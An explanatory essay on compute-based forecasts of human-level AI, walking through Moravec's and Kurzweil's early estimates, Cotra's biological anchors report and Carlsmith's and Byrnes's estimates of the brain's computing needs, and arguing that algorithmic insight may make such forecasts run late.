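# Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI: why they may run late, and the case for progress through insight

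## What a compute-based forecast is

A compute-based forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability by estimating when the necessary computation will become affordable. The forecaster picks a target, often AI that matches people in all areas, and estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to produce or run such a system. They then extrapolate the falling price of computing to find when somebody could pay for that many operations. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making such forecasts in the 1970s. The best known today is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which gave a median date near 2052.

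Compute-based forecasts are attractive because the price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for a century, and nobody has a comparable graph of progress toward human-level AI. Their weakness is that the computation a task needs depends on how well people know how to do it. Critics therefore argue that the predicted dates are too late. They think human-level intelligence may need far less computation than biology suggests, and that over several decades new ideas will matter more than new chips.

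### The units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. We measure the amount of computation by counting these operations. FLOP/s is a computer's speed, the number of operations it does each second.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, at $1,600 and about 83 trillion FLOP/s. If a finished program needed 10 trillion FLOP/s to think at human speed, that would be its running compute, and the card could do enough arithmetic for eight copies at once.

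Creating an AI system can take far more compute than running it. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which begin in a random state. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as trial and error on a huge scale. The network makes a guess at an example, and the training procedure adjusts its internal wiring to make a right answer more likely next time. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process. Matuschak (2023), in *GPT-4*, puts it at 3.1×10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would need about 119 years to do that much computation. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the figure is 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, or about 8,000 years on the same card.

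Now suppose a researcher finds a learning method that reaches GPT-3's performance with a tenth of the operations. The card would need 12 years instead of 119. Its physical compute is the same, but its *effective compute* has increased tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it, relative to a base year. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Because these factors get large, people in the field count them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

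### The general form

The forecast date is the first year in which

money spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute required

*Money spent* is the amount someone will spend on one system. *FLOP per dollar* is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. An RTX 4090 that ran at full speed for three years would deliver about 5×10¹⁸ FLOP for each dollar of its purchase price, excluding electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* attributes much of the growth in the size of training runs to improvement in this term. *Algorithmic efficiency* starts at 1 in the base year and rises as researchers find ways to get the same results with less compute. *Compute required* is the amount of compute needed to reach the target with the base year's algorithms. A forecast about running a mind rather than training one has the same form, with FLOP/s in place of FLOP and the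 price of a machine in place of the training budget.

The terms on the left multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the requirement is a million times (six orders of magnitude) above what anyone can afford in the base year, and each of the three terms grows tenfold per decade. Together they gain three orders of magnitude per decade, so the forecast date is 20 years after the base year.

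Forecasters perhaps take too much comfort from this arithmetic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) remarks that even if an estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by orders of magnitude, the date shifts by relatively few years. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, a tenfold error shifts the date by a little over three years. But the shift is larger when growth is slower. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) assumed a thousandfold improvement every 20 years, and at that rate the same error shifts the date by nearly seven years.

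### Two early forecasts

The disagreement over whether human-level AI needs more compute or more insight is about as old as compute-based forecasts. Moravec came to the method out of frustration with slow computers. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls trying to give a computer stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s and finding the machine hopelessly underpowered even for that. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

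To estimate how much computing speed a mind needs, Moravec began with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. It has about a million effective pixels, and the neurons at each one detect whether an edge or a moving boundary is there roughly ten times a second. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec says an efficient computer vision program needs over 100 calculations to do a similar job once. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion operations a second. Moravec then multiplied by about 10,000 to scale up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain.

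The date attached to that figure depended heavily on the assumed budget. In 1974, with a cruder brain estimate of 10¹², Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might wire together a million of Intel's new chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. No such programme appeared. By the end of the decade, he assumed a weapons laboratory's budget and a wait of about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer looked unlikely, and the estimate became a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030, with most of the delay due to the smaller budget.

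In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10¹³ operations a second by the end of the 2000s, and home machines costing $1,000 to match them by 2030. Those dates are for hardware. For the intelligence itself, Moravec allowed 40 years in the same book, which means about 2028, and in 1991 placed robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. People often say that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and an imaginary Moravec announces exactly this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an attack on the whole method. Yudkowsky's reading has some basis, since Moravec did believe that hardware set the timetable. A chapter of Moravec's next book (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*) opens with the sentence "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

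Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. His projection assumed that specialised circuits would make the calculations in neural networks at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

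Kurzweil also distinguished the AI from the hardware, which he called "necessary but not sufficient". An article reprinted in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) predicts that a $1,000 computer will match the brain by around 2020 and that the software will largely follow by 2029. Kurzweil argued that the software would be ready by then because brain scanning was improving exponentially and would show engineers how the brain works. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs this argument and points out that Kurzweil shows that understanding grows fast in some sense, but never compares its pace with that of hardware or expresses it in years.

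### What came true

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early. Several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and Moravec notes that Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Personal machines were early too. By 2023, a $270 AMD graphics card could do 21.5 trillion FLOP/s, twice Moravec's estimate for the brain, at about a quarter of the price he predicted and seven years ahead of schedule.

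The computing power that $1,000 buys has fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil gives the latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. That makes 1.35×10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 150 times less than Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) makes the same comparison and finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. The size of the gap depends on what one counts as a calculation. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* puts the RTX 4090 at about 660 trillion low-precision operations a second, which would shrink the gap to a factor of about 50. Growth was slower than Kurzweil had assumed. The 2001 projection had computing per dollar doubling every year and speeding up, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* Kurzweil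 reports a doubling about every 16 months. Enough hardware was available to anyone with a bigger budget. The same book mentions a 2023 Google cloud system that performs 2.6×10¹⁹ operations a second, enough for 1,300 human brains by Kurzweil's estimate.

Moravec's supercomputers arrived in 2010 without human-level AI, but Moravec hadn't really promised that the two would come together. The forecast for "universal robots" is a fairer test. In 1991 Moravec said that the first of these would need a billion operations a second, would have roughly the brain power of a reptile, and would arrive between 2000 and 2010 to clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. The computing power arrived on time. In 2004 Moravec's company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles with about that much computing on board. By then Moravec was comparing a billion operations a second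 to the brain power of a guppy instead of a reptile. As McCarthy would have expected, meeting the compute requirement was not enough, and no robot in 2010 could cook such a meal.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast remains open. By 2005 he considered the hardware question more or less settled, and said in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), "So now the controversy is focused on the algorithms." Neither forecaster put a number on algorithmic efficiency or estimated the compute needed to train a mind, as opposed to running one, so later forecasters had to add both.

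### How a forecast can run late

A forecast is *conservative* if its dates are too late or its compute requirement is too high. Karnofsky uses the word this way and calls the opposite fault "aggressive". The term can be confusing because "conservative" suggests prudence, yet a date that is 20 years too late would badly serve anyone preparing for powerful AI.

The formula allows three ways for this to happen, and the invented example from earlier shows how much each can matter.

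- The forecaster sets the requirement too high. If the true figure is a thousand times lower, AI arrives after 10 years instead of 20. Karnofsky mentions technical reviewers who suspect an error of this type in Cotra's report, because the tasks an AI must learn may be cheaper to practise than Cotra assumed.
- Hardware or spending grows faster than assumed. If FLOP per dollar rises a hundredfold per decade rather than tenfold, the date moves up to year 15. AI that earns a lot of money before it reaches human level could have this effect, by paying for bigger training runs.
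- Algorithms improve faster than assumed. A steady hundredfold per decade again gives year 15. Algorithms can also improve in jumps: one discovery in year 5 that is worth a factor of 1,000 brings the date forward to year 10.

In this example, AI arrives in year 15 whether the hardware or the algorithms improve faster than expected. Someone who knew only that it had arrived five years early could not tell which was responsible. A late forecast is therefore poor evidence by itself for the power of ideas, and we have to measure hardware and algorithmic progress separately.

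The case for insight is about the compute requirement and the algorithms, not chip prices or budgets. If a forecast ran late only because companies spent more than anyone expected, that would be evidence for the other side. An *insight* here is a new idea that cuts the compute requirement by a large factor or makes a capability possible at all. For example, a child can sum the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, which takes 99 additions, or notice that they form 50 pairs that each sum to 101, which leaves one multiplication. For the numbers up to a million, the first method takes 999,999 additions and the second still takes one multiplication, so adding faster helps far less than noticing the pairs.

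A *paradigm* is a general way of building AI, such as writing search procedures by hand or training large neural networks. An insight may improve the current paradigm or start a new one. Researchers regularly find improvements within a paradigm, and a forecaster who extrapolates past algorithmic progress already assumes they will find more. Insight would make such a forecast too late only if new ideas were larger or more frequent than the trend implies, or if the estimate of the compute required was wrong from the start.

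## How the biological anchors report reaches its date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when someone will be able to afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her rough measure was AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She shared the report only as a draft, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she warned early readers that the estimates were "very much in flux". The report still became what Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the "landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s".

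Cotra's model has the general form given earlier, with 2020 as the base year. The compute requirement was by far the hardest term to estimate, because nobody had trained a human-level system. She therefore asked how much computation went into making a human brain, the one definite case of general intelligence. The answer depends on whether one counts a single childhood, all of animal evolution or something in between, so the report has six estimates, which she called anchors.

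### From a brain to a model

Cotra's central estimate for the brain's computing speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 100 times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. She multiplied it by ten because she thought the neural networks of 2020 were probably somewhat less efficient than brains. Some of her evidence came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report and had found that human technologies tended to use between 10 and 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Her figures imply that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run at human speed, though other researchers dispute both the brain estimate and the adjustment.

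In theory, about 120 RTX 4090s, which cost roughly $190,000, can run the model. The cost of training pushes the forecast date out to 2052. If running the model were the obstacle, the date would already be in the past.

For that estimate, Cotra needed to know how big the model would be. A neural network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they roughly correspond to the brain's synapses. In the networks of 2020, each parameter was used in 1 to 100 operations every time the network processed an input. Cotra estimated from how fast people read, speak and react that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by the product of these two figures gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a middle value of 3×10¹⁴, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

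Bigger models also need more practice. Cotra estimated from theory and from past training runs that the number of training samples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. Her examples use this formula, where *P* is the parameter count:

number of samples = 1,700 × *P*^0.8

A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs about six times as many samples. It also does ten times as much arithmetic on each sample, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute. This means an error of one order of magnitude in the brain figure becomes an error of nearly two in the training compute.

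### Horizon length

A sample can be anything from one word to several years of experience. Cotra's *horizon length* is the amount of experience needed to judge whether a change to the model improved it. When a language model guesses the next word of a text, the right answer follows at once, so the horizon can be as short as one word. For a model that answers customer service calls, it is at most the few minutes a call lasts. A model meant to pick up an unfamiliar profession might have to learn for months before anyone could tell whether the change had helped.

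Cotra measured horizons in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The training cost is then

training compute = running compute × horizon length × number of samples

with running compute in FLOP per subjective second.

Cotra tried this on a modest task, a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person can. She assumed a network bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 65 billion training samples for a network of that size. A person takes a few hours to learn a game well, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Multiplying the FLOP per subjective second, the number of samples and the horizon in seconds gives about 2×10²⁵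 FLOP. (The report's calculation lists 10¹¹ parameters, but its answer follows only from the 3 billion in the text.) At an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training would cost $200 million, and Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for a program that learns games.

The transformative model with a horizon of one year has 3×10¹⁴ parameters and needs about 6.5×10¹⁴ samples. Each sample lasts 3.2×10⁷ seconds, and each second takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, so training takes 2×10³⁸ FLOP in total. At the same price, that would cost 2×10²¹ dollars, more than ten million times what the world economy produces in a year. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the same model would cost a million times less.

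The date depends heavily on the horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible.

Cotra bases her argument for a long horizon on how slowly AI systems learn. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text. Transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would have to take over unfamiliar jobs or do original science. The standard training procedure had not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades of use. Cotra therefore expected researchers to use *meta-learning*, in which the standard procedure searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have produced animals' ability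 to learn in a similar way. Feedback in evolution came about once a generation, after months or years, and without a better guide Cotra took that as the default horizon for AI too.

This argument depends on Cotra's judgement that it was "relatively unlikely" that researchers would design by hand a learning algorithm close to human efficiency. Somebody who expects such an insight has little reason to accept the long horizon, and would also think the samples formula sets the requirement much too high.

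Even without a discovery of that kind, the horizon might be shorter. Parents praise children for brushing their teeth decades before the benefits arrive, and people could likewise reward a model for actions likely to help later. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into long plans. Or skill over short periods might carry over to longer ones. Cotra's example was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. A typical game takes about 20 minutes, but the system trained with a horizon of about two minutes, because its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

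Real training would probably mix samples of many lengths, and the compute required depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose 80% of the samples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on by factors of ten up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes. If the fraction at each step is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody had data that could settle which mixture was right.

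### The six anchors

Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor, alongside three anchors based on other quantities. She weighted each of the six by the probability that it best describes the least compute that would have been enough in 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes or counts | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
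| Neural network, short horizon | Samples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, samples of 1 to 32 years | 3×10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Samples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Samples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
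| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The short-horizon median is roughly 500,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Cotra's medians for the neural network anchors are somewhat lower than the formula would give if she had just multiplied midpoints, because she combined whole probability distributions.

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 for three reasons. AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, babies may be born with useful expectations that a network has to learn, and Christiano's comparison suggested that human technologies cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts.

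Even 10²⁷ FLOP looked too low to Cotra. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. Plenty of companies could have spent hundreds of times more, and she thought one of them would probably have built transformative AI if that had been enough. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸. The argument is reasonable if companies know what to build, but much weaker if they lack a necessary idea, since no company in 2020 could have bought a training method that nobody had thought of. Cotra could largely set that possibility aside at this stage because she was asking what could be done with the algorithms of 2020, or with a few years' work on them.

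The genome anchor is closer to what people who expect progress through insight have in mind. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far less than it would take to list the strength of every synapse. Evolution only had to search among these compact recipes for brains, rather than among all possible brains. If researchers could do the same, they might train a model with 750 million parameters instead of 3×10¹⁴. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design a network that did so much with so few parameters.

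Cotra also tested the genome anchor against existing research. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so the anchor implies that a model that learned video games as quickly as a person would cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried to build such models with limited success, but they should have succeeded if training cost that little. Cotra still gave the anchor a 10% weight, mostly because the size of the genome might indicate how many long samples an ordinary network needs.

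Cotra chose the weights by judgment, not by formula. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, because it assumes a model bigger than the brain, a horizon of about a year and no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because she expected shortcuts to cut the horizon by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but was less sure that they could cut it to minutes. She put 10% on the possibility that every anchor is too low, and wrote that she could understand somebody choosing 25%, but not 50%.

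### The nematodes

The evolution anchor has attracted the most ridicule. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She used nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive today, to estimate the computation in all nervous systems at a typical moment. She assumed 10²¹ worms at 10,000 FLOP/s each, which makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

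Retellings sometimes use different numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* has 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP/s each, which gives the same total. Elsewhere, Cotra's report uses 3×10²⁴ FLOP/s for all our ancestors together, which would lower the total to 3×10⁴⁰, but a factor of three hardly matters when the inputs involve this much guesswork.

The objection to the evolution anchor is that nematodes did most of the computation it counts. By Cotra's figures, the seven billion people alive in 2020 did nearly as much computing as all the nematodes, but there were no people for almost all of the period she counted. It's hard to see why training an AI should require anything comparable to half a billion years of nematode computation. Astral Codex Ten finds the assumption bizarre but doesn't argue the point, since the total can only matter as an extreme upper bound.

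Cotra knew that evolution was wasteful. The number of animals depends on how many their habitat can feed, and survival often depends on luck. Researchers could use smaller populations and clearer tests. She also pointed out that AlphaStar took less compute than one second of evolution. If AI needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

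Cotra left the median at 10⁴¹ anyway, partly because the count might be too low in other ways. For example, it leaves out whatever came before true neurons. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI that learned as animals evolved would need a simulated world, and that Cotra's formula leaves out the compute to run it. She expected the environment to take little compute compared with the model. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed the criticisms and made an alternative estimate from thermodynamics.

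Objections to the evolution anchor's nematode calculation barely affect the median date of 2052. When the anchors are ordered from least to most compute, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the halfway point lies in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. If we remove both the lifetime and the evolution anchors and rescale the rest, the halfway point is still inside the medium-horizon anchor, slightly nearer its low-compute end. This calculation is only approximate because the anchors overlap. To argue for a much earlier date, a critic has to challenge the neural network anchors, through the brain figure, the samples formula or the horizon length.

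### Three kinds of growth

The other terms in the model determine when somebody will be able to afford all this. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the assumptions.

- **Hardware.** The price of a given amount of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and the improvement levels off after six orders of magnitude.
- **Spending.** Budgets for a single training run rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. They stop at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit Cotra took from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
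- **Algorithms.** The compute required halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

On the medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two years, a factor of 32 between 2025 and 2035. Over the same ten years, spending also contributes a factor of 32, and hardware improves by a factor of 16. Together these multiply to about 16,000, or just over four orders of magnitude. Growth slows later as each of the three approaches its limit.

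The figure for algorithms came mainly from OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They found faster progress over shorter periods in other fields. In translation, for instance, a new design called the Transformer outperformed a system from three years earlier while using 61 times less training compute.

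Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than in image recognition, which has a simple, well-defined benchmark that large groups of researchers compete on. Nobody can work directly on reducing the compute needed to train transformative AI, because nobody has trained such a system, so any reductions have to come from work on other problems. Transformative AI might also need several separate skills, such as vision and language, and progress on one would not necessarily help with the others.

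These are fair reasons for caution, but they do not determine how far to adjust, and Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" on this. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time cuts the requirement by a factor of about 180, a two-year halving time by a factor of 32, and a three-year halving time by a factor of only about 10. Cotra also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model.

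The limits on algorithmic progress attracted less attention than the halving times but may matter as much. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress could reduce the compute needed for training by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100. If the requirement halved every two years, it would reach that limit in about 20 years, well before 2052. The limit was a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and 100,000 for the evolution anchor, on the view that the approaches needing the most compute leave the most room for reducing it. Anyone who thinks the right idea could reduce training compute by a factor of a million disagrees with these limits at least as much as with the halving times.

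### The result

The combined model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Of the remaining 22%, 10 percentage points are for the case in which every anchor is too low. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case, an assumption she called "somewhat conservative". The rest is the chance that one of the higher anchors is right and that even the budgets of 2100 will not buy enough compute.

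Cotra rounded her own median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Epoch AI reports that she thought the model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could cause delays. She also thought it probably understates the chance over the longer run, because by then researchers will likely have found ways to build transformative AI that don't rely on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

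## How much compute a human-level mind needs to run

Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain draws on the work of Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and warned that the science was "very far from settled".

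An amount of compute that is enough to run a human-level mind may be more than is necessary. In Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he imagines someone who wants to build a bridge and has only ever seen one. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Much of the dispute about running compute is over how much less compute than the brain a better design could use.

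### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the connections where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasoned that events inside a cell matter to thinking only if they change the signals it sends, so a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main cost is then

running compute = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

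The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thought the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. One FLOP per spike at each synapse covers a simple model of the spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The low figures multiply to 10¹³ FLOP/s and the high ones to 10¹⁷, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. Two of those four orders of magnitude come from the number of FLOPs per spike, which can't be counted directly.

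A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which gives the same range. He expected learning to fit within that range too, partly because some of the changes involved are slow. The brain has other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, but most are slower or less precise than spikes and probably add little to the total.

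The range could still be too low or too high. One very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, although he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned that way.

As a check, he took parts of the nervous system that computers can roughly imitate and scaled them up. Moravec had estimated that the retina does a billion calculations a second, based on detecting edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's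 figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, while scaling up the neural network figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Together, the two estimates span eight orders of magnitude.

Comparing the visual cortex with image classifiers gives much lower estimates. The classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if recognising pictures were all it did, scaling up by neuron count would put the whole brain at only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and classifiers make mistakes that people don't.

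One upper limit on the brain's computation comes from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith also mentioned a method based on how much information moves around the brain, but did not examine it closely.

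He put most weight on the spike count. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a mind needs more than 10²¹.

Two examples in Carlsmith's report suggest treating these numbers with caution. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from their field to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter any part of it, they could not work out how the chip processed information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

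### One gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, used Carlsmith's formula with lower estimates. He traced the higher synapse count to an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded up several figures at once. He kept the range of firing rates but thought the low end more likely. He also thought one FLOP per spike was plenty, since one account of how a neuron combines its inputs amounts to a few simple logical operations.

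| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Running compute | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| RTX 4090s, at full speed | 0.12 to 1,200 | 0.12 to 1.2 |

Byrnes treated 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound, which is close to the speed of an RTX 4090 graphics card. He gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one such card could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both probabilities assume that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have worked on making it efficient, so they are not forecasts of when somebody will find out how.

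Byrnes's estimate is far below what other forecasters expected. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was that running an AI on a par with humans would take 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first such AI. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes suspected they were assuming that no important new algorithms would be found. He also noted that the Metaculus test was easier to pass than his own, so a huge and inefficient model might pass it by brute force.

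The estimate also depends on which operations are counted. A commenter on Byrnes's post assumed that a computer must update every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, and got 6.8×10¹⁶ operations a second using slightly fewer synapses than Byrnes did.

Even the top of Carlsmith's range comes to about 1,200 cards, which would cost $1.9 million. Any large AI company could afford that.

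### Memory

A human-level mind also needs enough memory to hold what it knows, and a chip that can fetch it fast enough. Carlsmith assumed that memory would be adequate. Byrnes estimated how much a person knows by comparison with GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes in a standard format. He guessed that they would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that this would still hold 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person knows. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up one gigabyte. He thought that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores it, so the whole cortex might hold 10 gigabytes. Somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

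If the brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information, an RTX 4090, which can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, could go through all of it 100 times a second. This estimate implies that the brain stores only one bit for every thousand synapses, which seems very wasteful. That may be partly because a brain can't reuse a piece of knowledge in many places at once. Each patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

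In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his headline probabilities, but the new limit weakens the case that a single graphics card is enough, because a mind near the limit wouldn't fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. His best answer is that people use very little of their knowledge at any moment. Someone may not think of a drawing from school, for example, until a friend mentions it. So a computer could perhaps keep most of a mind's knowledge in slower storage until it is needed.

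Another commenter objected that the estimate assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires. Comparing file sizes can't show whether it does, which is the hardest part of the question.

### Why a designed mind might need less

Byrnes's 10¹⁴ is a count of what brains do, and brains may do a lot of unnecessary work. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator, and that engineers who understood what the neurons compute could have a computer do it directly.

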